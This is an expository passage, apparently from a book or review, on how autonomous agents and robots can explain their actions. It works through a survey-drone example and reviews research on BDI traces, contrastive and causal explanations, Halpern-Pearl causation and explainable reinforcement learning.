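An explaining program that starts from "turn back" can go up to Plan B and report its condition, a low battery or strong wind, as the cause. If it continues to the goal above, it finds the purpose, which is to photograph the whole field. The original two-line drone could give only the cause. One early method for explaining such agents, by Maaike Harbers, paired a hierarchy of goals with a log of the agent's behaviour. The log is necessary because the hierarchy contains everything the agent might do, and an explanation has to be about what it did.

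Some reasons are prohibitions. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) describes a robot sent to a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford either item but not both. Its designers give it two instructions: leave with as many of the items as possible, and never leave with an item it hasn't paid for. They write these in temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for "always" and "eventually". The second instruction becomes roughly "for every item, it is always false that the robot holds it, has not bought it and has left the shop".

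Each instruction also has a priority and a weight. The robot will not break a higher-priority instruction even once to avoid any number of violations of a lower-priority one. If the priorities are equal, it multiplies the number of violations by the weight and prefers the smaller result. In the example, both weights are 1. Leaving one item behind breaks the first instruction once, and stealing it breaks the second once, so the two options would tie if the priorities were equal. But the rule against shoplifting has the higher priority, so the robot leaves the item behind and can truthfully give that priority as its reason.

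Arnold and colleagues object to robots that mention a social rule without using it. They consider "I'm just trying to help" manipulative if nothing in the robot's decision-making corresponds to helping. An explicit rule lets someone check the claim, but doesn't guarantee that the designers chose good rules or the right priorities.

### A "why did you do that?" button

In *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (2019), Koeman, Dennis and colleagues implemented this backward search for BDI agents. They used Gwendolen, a programming language for such agents, and adapted an existing debugging tool. Saving the agent's entire state at every step would slow the program down, so the tool logs only the changes and uses them to reconstruct the state at any point.

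The trace for a Gwendolen agent records when the agent:

- creates, selects or modifies an intention;
- finds that the condition of a plan is true;
- lists the plans it could use and selects one;
- performs an action.

Changes in beliefs and goals appear in this trace mostly as new or modified intentions. To explain an event, the program searches backwards for the most recent earlier event of the right type:

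| The user asks why the agent... | The program looks for... |
|---|---|
| performed an action | the selection of a plan that contains the action |
| selected a plan | the plan's condition, which the agent believed to be true, and the goal or event that the plan responds to |
| held a belief | the perception or plan step that produced the belief, unless the agent started with it |
| had a goal | the plan step that added the goal, unless the agent started with it |

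The search has to allow for agents that do several things at once. While the drone flies home, it might also be sending photographs to the operator. The last plan selected before it landed could then be the plan for sending photographs, which has nothing to do with landing. Koeman and colleagues give every intention an identification number, so the program can ignore events that belong to other intentions.

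The search could continue back to the start of the program, which would suit a programmer looking for a bug. For other users, it stops by default once it finds why the agent selected a plan or created an intention. Users can click on a belief in the explanation to ask where it came from. Koeman and colleagues also don't mention that the plan's earlier steps succeeded, because they expect most users to assume this. They do mention that the agent selected a plan containing the action, a link that an earlier system for programmers left unstated.

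A predicate dictionary then translates the result into English, so that "state(X)" becomes "the robot is in state X". A separate translation handles the symbols of the programming language, turning the one for a new goal into "added the goal". In one demonstration, a robot lifts rubble, and the user asks why it performed the action "lift_rubble". The trace shows that the robot started with the goal of holding rubble. The explanation includes the belief "at(5, 5)", which the user can click on to find out why the robot believed it was there. A rescuer would probably prefer the name of a room to coordinates, so much depends on how the dictionary is written.

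A more realistic test involved an uncrewed aircraft that inspects oil rigs. Its agent chooses a path between the rig's legs based on wind speed, wind direction and the acceptable level of risk. The developers helped write the dictionary, which turned "enactRoute(route2, t2)" into "enact route2 with target t2". They then reviewed sample explanations and confirmed that they would be useful to the intended users, who are experts in flying such aircraft and inspecting offshore structures.

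That was an informal evaluation by people who already knew how the program worked. The expert operators did not try the explanations, and nobody measured whether the explanations helped them understand the aircraft. The sample explanations still contained some of the program's internal notation. Koeman and colleagues called the system a prototype and planned a proper evaluation with users.

The answers are also incomplete when the conditions of several plans are true. Gwendolen by default selects the plan the programmer wrote first. The explanation reports that this plan's condition was true, but not that a later plan in the file also qualified. MYCIN had the same problem with rule order. The operator would need to ask why the agent did not use the other plan, and the prototype cannot answer "why not" questions, although later methods for BDI agents use the alternative to filter the reasons.

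### Turning votes into reasons

A decision can have several reasons behind it rather than a single rule or plan. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) explains the movements of an indoor robot whose controller, SemaFORR, chooses actions by a vote among small procedures called Advisors. Each Advisor has one reason for preferring some actions to others. For example, Greedy favours getting close to the target, while ElbowRoom favours keeping away from obstacles.

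A few Advisors act as strict rules and get their way without a vote. If the target is in plain view, one of them sends the robot towards it. Another forbids any move that would bring the robot too close to a wall, and if this rules out every forward move, the explanation is that there is not enough room to move forward. In all other cases, the remaining Advisors give each permitted action a score from 0 to 10, and the action with the highest total wins. Korpan and colleagues work through an example with four Advisors, in which the winning action is to move forward 1.6 metres:

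| Advisor and its reason | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Move forward 1.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| ElbowRoom: get far from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Convey: go where many earlier routes passed | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Explorer: go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 |

Greedy and ElbowRoom both gave the winner 10, but ElbowRoom also gave high scores to two other actions. To measure how strongly an Advisor prefers one action to the rest, the explaining program, WHY, calculates:

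support = (score for the action − the Advisor's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of its scores

Support for the winning action is 1.49 from Greedy, 0.71 from ElbowRoom, −0.34 from Convey and −0.78 from Explorer. The program uses a table of phrases to translate 1.49 as "want" and −0.78 as "don't want". It leaves out Advisors whose support is close to zero, in this case ElbowRoom and Convey. The resulting explanation is that the robot moved forward a lot because it wants to get close to the target, although it doesn't want to go somewhere it has already been.

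The sentence is accurate about the strongest preferences, but it omits ElbowRoom's extra point for moving forward, which decided the outcome. Without ElbowRoom's scores, moving forward and action 3 would have tied at 12 points each, and SemaFORR breaks ties at random. Greedy still mattered more, since without its scores action 3 would have won by 20 points to 12.

WHY can also answer "How sure are you that this is the right decision?" by combining two measures. The first, *G*, is supposed to show how much the Advisors agree. If *p* is the winner's total divided by the highest possible total, then *G* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), and a value near 0.5 counts as disagreement. In the example, *p* is 22/40, or 0.55, so *G* is about 0.50. The second measure, *T*, applies the support formula to the totals, which gives 0.66 here. Confidence is (0.5 − *G*) × *T*, which is close to zero in this case, so the robot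 replies that it is not sure about its decision because its reasons conflict.

These phrases can be misleading. The first measure depends only on the total, so if all four Advisors gave an action 5 out of 10, *p* would be 0.5 and the robot would report conflicting reasons even though the Advisors agreed. The confidence score also describes only the vote, not the robot's record of success. Korpan and colleagues did not check whether high-confidence decisions turned out better than low-confidence ones. They chose the boundaries between phrases by looking through thousands of decisions for values that seemed appropriate.

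In simulation, the robot travelled to 230 destinations on a large office floor and made 107,902 decisions. WHY explained each decision in less than 3 milliseconds on average. A readability formula put its sentences at about the level of an American sixth-grader, aged 11 or 12. Of the decisions that went to a vote, WHY described the robot as "not" sure about 55%, "only somewhat" sure about 43% and "really" sure about 2%. Korpan and colleagues had not yet tested the explanations on people, so the results don't show whether a person walking beside the robot would find them useful.

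They also suggest running SemaFORR alongside a different controller. WHY could then explain that controller's actions by citing any Advisors that would have supported them. This would allow almost any robot to give a spoken reason, including one with a learned policy that stores no reasons. But the Advisors would not have taken part in the decision, so "I want to get close to our target" could be false even if the robot was moving straight towards the target.

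## How does naming a key cause differ from showing the control logic?

The control logic is all the code, rules, numerical values or network weights that produced an action. A key cause is one or a few conditions that someone selects from that logic to answer a particular question. When the indoor robot explains that it moved to get close to its target, it gives a key cause. The table of votes behind the move is control logic, and only the table includes the extra point from ElbowRoom that decided the outcome.

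An explanation of the survey drone's return at the end of the sixth strip can name a key cause or show the control logic. The action values in the table below are for an imagined version of the drone that learned its policy by trial and error.

| Form of the answer | What the operator reads | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | if battery < 30% or wind > 12 m/s, turn back | the limits, and that either condition is enough | the readings on this flight |
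| Event list | strip 6 finished, battery 25%, wind 15 m/s, altitude, motor temperature, turn back | the readings and their order | which readings mattered |
| Action values | turn back 0.8, start next strip 0.3 | which action the drone preferred, and by how much | what in the state led to the preference |
| Key cause | "The battery was low" | a condition the operator can do something about | the wind, the limits and everything else |

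An operator with the code and the event list could work out the key cause, and would also discover that there were two key causes. Neither the code nor the list can be reconstructed from the key cause alone.

The drone's event list is unusually short. Koeman and colleagues' "why did you do that?" button has a sample trace for the rubble-lifting robot that uses seven entries to record that the robot adopted the goal of holding rubble. The agent selects an intention, confirms that it can still process it, generates a plan, selects the plan, adds the goal, modifies the intention and selects the intention again. These entries are accurate, but a rescuer would have to read all seven before reaching anything the robot did.

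Some of the detail matters, though. Another of their traces, from a small robot, records that the conditions of two plans were true and that the agent took the first one. The button's short answers leave out the plan that wasn't taken.

### "Because it has a Q-value of 1"

Many robots that learn by trial and error choose their actions using Q-values. A Q-value is the robot's learned estimate of the total reward it will collect from then on if it takes a given action in a given state. The robot normally picks the action with the highest Q-value, so "I moved straight because it has a Q-value of 1" accurately reports the control logic.

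Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, compared such answers with a second wording, "I moved straight because it has a 100% probability of reaching the table." They recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the answers of the 183 who took at least five minutes.

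Each participant saw four scenarios: a robot crossing a square island, a simulated robot moving between rooms, a robot arm sorting objects by colour, and a video of a real Nao robot walking towards a small table. Each scenario included two actions. For each action, the participant saw the situation before and after, a question to the robot, and the robot's answer in one of the two wordings, chosen at random. The participant then rated the answer from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful).

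Half of the questions asked why the robot did something, and half asked why it did not do something else. Answers to the second kind gave the numbers for both actions, such as Q-values of 0.621 for moving right and 0.744 for moving left.

| Average rating (0–10) | Q-value wording | Probability wording |
|---|---|---|
| 84 non-experts | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| – one action explained | 1.38 | 7.25 |
| – two actions compared | 2.50 | 7.88 |
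| 22 experts | 7.33 | 8.36 |
| – one action explained | 7.41 | 8.58 |
| – two actions compared | 7.26 | 8.15 |

The same sentence was nearly useless to non-experts, who had rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 0 to 2 out of 10, and quite useful to experts, who had rated theirs at 8 to 10. Comparing two actions helped the non-experts a little, perhaps because a Q-value is meaningful only when compared with the values of other actions. On the island, for example, the robot explained a move east by its Q-value of −0.411, and nobody could tell from that number alone whether east was a good choice.

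The paper's significance tests check whether the scores for each wording differ from 5, the midpoint of the scale, not whether the two wordings differ from each other. This matters little for the non-experts' gap of more than five points, but it makes the experts' one-point gap less certain. The ratings also measure only how useful an answer seemed to people who didn't have to act on it, a limitation that Cruz and colleagues acknowledge.

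The phrase "a 100% probability of reaching the table" mentions the robot's goal, while "a Q-value of 1" doesn't. Some of the improvement may therefore come from mentioning the goal, and the study cannot separate this from the effect of using a percentage.

The percentages are also translations of what the robot used. In one of the methods behind them, the program calculates the probability of success from the Q-value:

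probability ≈ ½ × log₁₀(Q-value ÷ total reward) + 1

The formula then limits the result to between 0 and 1. If the total reward for finishing is 1, a Q-value of 0.621 becomes 89.7%, the figure in one of the sample answers. A Q-value of 0.1 would become 50%, whether or not the robot succeeds half the time. Within those limits, a higher Q-value always gives a higher probability, so an operator can rely on the formula to learn how the robot ranked its actions, but should be more careful about reading the percentage as a success rate.

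Neither wording names a condition. A robot that moved right because a wall blocked the way ahead would report a number in both cases, and the operator would not learn about the wall.

### How people pick out a cause

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He argues that showing a chain of causes does not explain an event, because an ordinary user still has to find the part that matters. People rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes in fairly predictable ways.

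Naming a key cause leaves out a lot, as a story from experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky shows. In the story, a Mr Jones dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but a later diagram of it contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the crash.

Knowing which alternative the questioner has in mind rules out many causes as explanations. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the alternative was leaving it closed. It is a poor answer when the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. The philosopher Peter Lipton's rule is to explain why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q. In Miller's simplified table, flies and beetles both have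 six legs, but flies have five eyes and beetles have two. A program explaining why it labeled a picture as a fly rather than a beetle should therefore mention the five eyes and leave out the six legs.

People also prefer abnormal causes. Kahneman and Tversky gave some participants a version of the story in which Mr Jones took an unusual route home, and others a version in which he took his normal route but left early. When completing a sentence that began "if only", participants tended to undo the unusual route or the early departure, whichever was in their version. Similarly, faulty seals are a better explanation of the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* than oxygen in the atmosphere, because oxygen is present at every launch, even though the explosion needed both.

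People are also more likely to ask why when behaviour seems abnormal. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites research in which users asked more contrastive questions about an application the more inappropriate its behaviour seemed. The foil in such a question is often what the user expected to happen.

What counts as relevant depends on the listener. The speaker doesn't mention the oxygen partly because they assume everyone knows about it. When Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to imagine being relatives of the truck driver instead of relatives of Mr Jones, the participants more often mentally undid something the driver had done.

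These habits rule out some true answers about the drone, such as that it had reached the end of a strip. It had to do so before turning back when it did, but reaching the end of a strip is normal, the operator knows about it, and the drone would also have had to do it to start the seventh strip. Miller's review would also support giving a condition rather than a purpose here. Studies he cites found that people usually explain a successful action by its goal, but give more weight to a missing precondition when something has prevented the action. Since part of the field is still unphotographed, "the battery was low" is more helpful than "I want to photograph the whole field".

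A designer who builds these preferences into a system must know what the operator considers normal. On a farm where the wind picks up every afternoon, strong wind is unremarkable to the farmer but may surprise a visiting pilot. The system must also apply the preferences only to causes it has already established as true. Miller suggests that an agent trying to gain someone's trust might sometimes do better with a less likely explanation that is more convincing. But an operator deciding whether to change a battery or wait for calmer weather needs the actual cause.

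He also concludes that people find statistical facts unsatisfying unless they come with a cause. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most students got about 50%. The high ratings for the robot's percentages don't necessarily contradict this, because Cruz and colleagues gave participants no causal answer, such as "there is a wall ahead", to compare them with.

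### Using the foil as a filter

Winikoff turned selection by contrast into an algorithm for BDI agents. In his staff-card example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen's coffee is free but poor, and the agent needs a staff card to get it, either its own or a colleague's. Ann's office has better coffee, but the agent can get it only if she is in. The shop's coffee is good but expensive. Ann is out, a colleague's card is available, and the agent has money. The agent gets its own card and then gets coffee from the kitchen.

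To answer "Why did you get your own card?", the algorithm starts at that action in the goal-plan tree and works upwards, collecting three types of factor:

- **Desires:** the goals above the action. It leaves out goals that only offer a choice between options, because "I wanted coffee" is less informative than "I wanted kitchen coffee".
- **Beliefs:** the conditions that made the action and the goals above it possible, and the conditions that ruled out other options.
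- **Valuings:** the agent's preferences for the options it chose over others that were available.

This produces six factors. For the question "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the algorithm finds the point in the tree where the two actions branch, which is the goal of getting a staff card. It drops the goals and conditions that the two actions share and any choices made higher in the tree.

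| Factor in the full answer | In the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | No, either card would serve this goal |
| A staff card was available | No, this was a condition for kitchen coffee with either card |
| Ann was not in her office | No, this affected where to get coffee |
| The agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No, this also affected where to get coffee |
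| The agent had its own card | Yes |
| The agent preferred using its own card to using a colleague's | Yes |

The algorithm also drops the preconditions of actions the agent took before the one in question. Winikoff reasons that someone who asks about an action implies it was the first one they didn't expect.

How many factors a foil removes from the explanation depends on where the foil sits in the tree. If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the two actions branch at the top of the tree, where the agent chose a source of coffee. The same rules then keep all six factors, including Ann's absence, which has no bearing on the shop. A question with no stated foil also gets all six, because going to the shop is one of the possible foils.

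To measure more generally how much shorter contrastive answers are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees. Each had at least 20 nodes, up to five levels and up to five branches at each goal. He based these settings on an existing tree for a pancake-making robot. For every action in every tree, he counted the factors in the full answer and in the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

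The contrastive answer is a filtered version of the full one, so it can never be longer. He does not give a single overall percentage for how much shorter it is. For full answers of more than 10 factors, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly constant as the full answer grew, so the reduction in length grew too. Contrastive answers were also substantially shorter for two programs from a competition for such agents, an elevator controller and a logistics application.

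These results suggest that contrastive answers would remain manageable in a large program. However, they measure the number of factors in an answer, and a short list can still omit what the operator wanted. In one of Winikoff's pancake scenarios, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The full answer mentions that the first side is ready, that the robot wants to cook pancakes, and that it has a spatula. The contrastive answer explains why the robot didn't flip the pancake by throwing it, so it is just "I did this because I have a spatula". Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would need to know that the first side was ready, which the contrastive answer omits. Participants in Winikoff's survey preferred the full answer in this scenario.

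### When either cause would have been enough

Contrast does not determine which cause the drone should name. The low battery and the strong wind both explain why the drone returned instead of starting the seventh strip, which is the foil. Comparing the return with the previous check doesn't help either, because both readings crossed their limits between the fifth strip and the sixth.

Under the "but-for" test, a common test for causes that is also used in law, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Neither the drone's low battery nor the wind passes this test, because either one alone would have made the drone turn back. Philosophers call such an event overdetermined, and the test wrongly implies that it had no cause.

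Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation meant to handle such cases. It describes a situation with variables and equations. For the drone, let L be 1 if the battery is low, W be 1 if the wind is strong and R be 1 if the drone returns. The policy is then:

R = 1 if L = 1 or W = 1

On this flight, all three are 1. To count as a cause, a condition must pass three checks. First, the condition and the outcome must both have happened. Second, changing the condition must change the outcome, possibly with some other variables held fixed. Third, the cause must contain nothing unnecessary, so "the battery was low and it was Tuesday" does not qualify.

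The versions of the definition differ in which values the other variables may be held at. The 2001 original and the 2005 update allow values that did not occur. For example, we can test whether the low battery was a cause by setting the wind to calm (W = 0), although it was not calm. The drone then returns if the battery is low and carries on if it isn't, so the low battery is a cause. The wind is also a cause by the same reasoning.

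*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. When only the battery level is changed, the wind therefore stays strong and the return still happens, so the low battery alone is not a cause. Changing both conditions together prevents the return, so the cause is the pair, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause".

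| | Low battery | Strong wind | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | fails | fails | passes |
| 2001 and 2005 definitions | cause | cause | not a cause, because one member is enough |
| 2015 definition | part of a cause | part of a cause | cause |

Halpern's example is a forest fire with two possible sources, a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. He points out that the 2015 definition can distinguish a fire that either source could have started alone from one that needed both. If the drone turned back only when the battery was low *and* the wind was strong, each condition would pass the but-for test and count as a cause under every version of the definition. The earlier versions therefore give the same result for this policy as for one where either condition is enough, although an operator needs to tell the two policies apart.

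Ordinary English has the same weakness. "I turned back because the battery was low and the wind was strong" could describe a drone that turns back only when both conditions hold, or one that turns back when either does. An operator who assumes the first may replace the battery and then see the drone turn back again because the wind is still strong.

A measure of responsibility by Hana Chockler and Halpern, which Miller describes, rates the drone's battery and the wind equally. It scores a cause 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that cause alone changes the outcome. A cause that passes the but-for test scores 1. Changing the battery changes the outcome only after one other change, to the wind, so the battery scores ½, and the wind scores ½ for the same reason.

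Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that equations alone cannot match people's judgments about causes, and adds a theory of what is normal. A drone could use this theory to choose between the wind and the low battery. On a farm with strong winds every afternoon, the low battery would be the less normal condition, so the drone would name it as the cause. But the operator would then hear about only one of the two problems they need to solve.

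Which event counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model includes. In a well-known example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. If the model includes only who threw, the two throws have the same status. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, all versions of the definition identify Suzy's throw, and not Billy's, as the cause.

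The drone's code can have the same structure. In many programming languages, a program that evaluates "battery low or wind strong" skips the wind test if the battery is low. In a model that includes this detail, the battery is the only cause, just as Suzy's throw was. If the two tests were in the opposite order, the wind would be the only cause. The explanation "I turned back because the battery was low" would match every step the program executed but still mislead the operator.

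Halpern shows that a different addition can have the opposite effect. If the model records whether the return resulted from the battery only, the wind only, or both, the low battery and the strong wind each become full causes, even under the 2015 definition. He considers this reasonable, since including those variables suggests that someone cares how the event came about. He also admits he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition of causation right, and that the best one can do is show it is useful.

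An answer that names only one cause can lead the operator to the wrong next step. If the drone reports only that its battery was low, the operator fits a fresh one and sends the drone back up. If the wind is still at 15 m/s, the drone turns back at its next check, and the operator may suspect a faulty battery sensor. More dangerously, the operator may have concluded from the first answer that the drone can work safely in a 15 m/s wind, because the answer didn't mention wind. If the drone reports only the wind, the operator waits for calm weather and launches with the battery at 25%.

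Adding "and either would have been enough" to "The battery was low and the wind was strong" prevents these mistakes. To add that clause, the explaining program has to test the conditions separately and together instead of stopping at the first one that holds. This is easy with two conditions, but a program explaining a much larger policy would have to limit its search and could miss a combination that matters.

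### When people need the full logic

A key cause is an answer to one question from one person. Someone who is looking for a fault or has to approve a system for use often can't say in advance which question will matter.

Suppose the drone's wind sensor reports kilometres per hour, but the code treats the number as metres per second. A reading of 15 would be a light breeze of about 4 m/s. The explanation "The wind was strong" would accurately describe the program's conclusion without revealing the error. A programmer could find the mistake by comparing the raw reading, the sensor's manual and the line of code.

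A detail that is useless to the operator may be the most important one after an accident. If the drone had crashed on its way home, investigators would want the motor temperatures, which a good answer to "Why did you turn back?" leaves out. A system that stored only its short explanations would have no record of them.

A certifier has to judge what the drone would do in every combination of battery level and wind, including those it has never encountered. The two-line policy shows that the drone has a wind limit, which a hundred truthful reports of "the battery was low" would not establish.

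There is also some evidence that ordinary users benefit from fuller explanations. Miller describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which a program recommended songs and explained its choices. The explanations varied in soundness (how correct they were) and completeness (how many of the underlying causes they included). Participants were then asked why the program had recommended particular songs. Explanations that were both sound and complete gave them the most accurate understanding, but took more effort to use. Participants liked sound but incomplete explanations least, and asked for more clarification when given them.

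Naming a true key cause gives a sound but incomplete explanation, so this result is evidence against relying on it alone. It is less clear how far the result applies to operators, because the participants were learning how a recommendation program worked in general, while an operator often needs to deal with a single event. Kulesza and colleagues drew three principles from their work (be sound, be complete, don't overwhelm), and Miller notes that the last conflicts with the other two.

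Even programmers may not want to read a complete record of what a program did. Koeman and colleagues describe an earlier tool, WHY-LINE, that records a Java program's execution and lets its developers ask why it did or didn't produce a certain output. Developers found faults substantially faster with it. The tool needed the complete record, but developers explored it by asking questions. Keeping that record also made the tool unsuited to programs that ran for more than a few minutes or handled a lot of data.

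### Answers in layers

An operator and an investigator do not need separate systems if short answers and full records are layers of the same explanation. For the drone, the layers might be:

- "I turned back because the battery was low and the wind was strong. Either would have been enough."
- "The battery was at 25%, and my limit is 30%. The wind was at 15 m/s, and my limit is 12."
- The two-line policy.
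- The full trace, with the raw sensor readings.

Most operators would stop at the first or second layer. Koeman and colleagues suggest adding levels of detail to their button, like those in software logs, which programmers can set to show only serious errors or every minor event. A user who found an answer inadequate could then "drill down". The published prototype did not include these levels.

In Miller's imagined example, a user asks why a program labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs. When the user asks how it knows, it highlights the legs it counted. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it refers to the examples it learned from. The user goes from the decision to the evidence and then to the training, and can stop at any point. The program has to keep track of what it has already explained, or it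 will repeat itself.

Layered explanations help only if the operator has a reason to ask for the next layer. "The battery was low" sounds complete, as did the self-driving car's first answer about the pedestrian, so an operator who believes it will get a new battery without asking for more. The top layer should therefore include every cause that would have been enough by itself to produce the action. If it leaves out other reasons, it can at least give their number, as in "this was one of four reasons".

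The short answer and the trace also have to come from the same record. If separate programs produce them, they can disagree, and an operator who never opens the trace won't find out.

The drone's layers end in a rule that a person can read, while those of the robots in the Q-value study end in learned numbers. The explanation "a 95.8% probability of reaching the table" comes from a Q-value of 0.744, which in turn comes from a table of numbers or the weights of a network, learned over many trials. The controller stores no further reason for an operator who keeps asking why.

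## How can a controller that stores no reasons be explained?

A controller that learns by trial and reward keeps the results of its experience but not the experience itself. Suppose the survey drone learned its policy in simulated flights, with a crash counting as −1. In simplified form, the learning program adjusts the value of each action like this:

new value = old value + step size × (outcome − old value)

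If the value of "start next strip" was 0.6, the drone crashed and the step size is 0.1, the new value is 0.6 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.6), or 0.44. The drone is now less likely to start another strip in that state. But 0.44 doesn't show that the drone crashed, let alone whether the battery ran out or a gust blew it into a tree. After thousands of flights, the drone may reliably turn back in the right states without storing any reason for doing so. A neural network is even harder to read, because the same weights produce the values for every state.

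Because the controller stores no reasons, an explaining program has to get them from another source, such as a description of the task, the reward, a simulator or a person who knows the machine.

### What each action is likely to lead to

*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) explains an action by its likely results. A Markov decision process describes a task by listing its states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. A program can use this description to calculate the policy with the highest expected total reward, but the calculation is far too long to show to a user.

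However, the total can be split into terms. Each term is the expected number of times a situation will occur, multiplied by its reward. In the invented figures below, getting home earns a reward of 1, and the drone has an 85% chance of getting home if it turns back.

| Contribution to the value | Turn back | Start next strip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting home | 0.85 | 0.25 | +0.60 |
| Photographing the strip | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
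| Strain on the motors | −0.05 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.30 | +0.50 |

Khan and colleagues' program selects the fewest terms that prove the chosen action is the best, even if every omitted term takes its worst value. They call this a minimal sufficient explanation. For the drone, getting home contributes 0.85. At worst, the photographs add nothing and the motors subtract 0.10, which leaves 0.75. This is still more than 0.30, so one term is enough. The program would then use a sentence template to report that turning back is the only action likely to get the drone home.

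In one test, the program recommended university courses, using the records of 14,000 undergraduates to estimate the probabilities. Of the four possible terms, 134 of the 182 explanations needed one and the other 48 needed two. In another test, a system decided when to prompt a person with dementia who was washing their hands, and the explanations were for the caregiver. None of the 382 explanations needed more than six of the 19 possible terms. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

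Khan and colleagues also showed 37 students three explanations each. The students said they understood 59% of them without further information. They initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of the 111 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of those. The wording probably made the explanations harder to understand. In one sample, a choice of courses would lead to "CoursesCompleted = 6" about 0.86 times. In another, meant for the caregiver, the system would reach a state with no prompt about 12.71 times. That number isn't a plain count, because the calculation gives less weight to later visits.

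The larger problem is that the method needs a complete description of the task, including every probability. Designers often train a controller by trial and error because they don't have such a description. The method also cannot justify suboptimal actions, which a learned policy will sometimes choose.

### Splitting the reward

A designer who can't describe the whole task may still be able to split its reward into parts with names. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the designer does this before training begins. For the drone:

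reward = reward for getting home + reward for photographs + penalty for motor strain

The controller then learns a separate value for each part, and the value of an action is the sum of these values. The table above could come from this kind of training instead of a task description. Its last column can be used to answer "Why did you turn back instead of starting the next strip?" The drone turned back mainly to get home, even though it meant missing some photographs.

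Researchers call this comparison a reward difference explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a separate survey with the same main title, also covers a shorter version, which keeps only the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. This is again called a minimal sufficient explanation, but here it is applied to the differences. For the drone, +0.60 for getting home outweighs −0.15 for the lost photographs, so the answer can leave out the motors.

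If the controller chooses its actions by adding up these numbers, the explanation accurately reports what the controller compared, but not where the numbers came from. The table doesn't include the battery or the wind, so an operator who hears that the drone turned back to get home safely still doesn't know what to fix. The 2022 survey likewise concludes that explanations based on rewards may help laypeople understand a policy's objectives, but that people need something more before they can act on them. The method also can't be used on a controller that has already been trained on a single combined reward.

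### A causal map of the task

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) adds to the explanation some of the steps between an action and its goal. Its main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train an army and attack an opponent.

A person first draws a graph of nine variables and four actions, showing which variables affect which others and through which actions. In the game, building a supply depot increases the number of depots. This affects the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. The graph shows the direction of each effect but not its size, so the program estimates the sizes by fitting equations to the agent's recorded experience during training.

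The program answers "Why did you build a supply depot?" by following the graph from the action to the reward. It reports only the first and last links, because a long chain would overwhelm the user. To answer "Why didn't you build barracks?", it uses the equations to estimate when building barracks would have been better, and compares those conditions with the current state. In the published example, the agent has one supply depot and the estimate is three. The program answers that it is more desirable to build a supply depot, to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. It leaves out the two numbers, although most people would find "I have one depot, and I would want three before building barracks" more useful.

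Madumal and colleagues first tested whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. The predictions were right 94.7% of the time in *StarCraft II*. In five other standard tasks, the best equations were right between 57% and 86% of the time.

They then recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into four equal groups. Participants watched five clips of the agent playing, and all but the group without explanations could ask it "why" and "why not" questions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none.

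| Type of explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| One relevant variable, in a template from Khan and colleagues | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the participants without explanations learned very little from watching. Participants given the simpler causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or a single variable (p = 0.034). These explanations did not significantly increase trust in the agent, and Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

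The method's main requirement is that somebody supplies a correct graph. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes a method that learns the graph from data instead. In another *StarCraft II* task, the learned graph had no link from the number of workers to the amount of money, even though workers collect the money. The agent hadn't tried building more workers often enough for the method to detect the link.

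Even a perfect graph describes how the game works, not what the agent's controller responds to. The program assumes the agent builds depots because they eventually lead to a reward. It would give the same explanation for an agent that had learned to build one every two minutes regardless of what else was happening.

### Simulating what else could have happened

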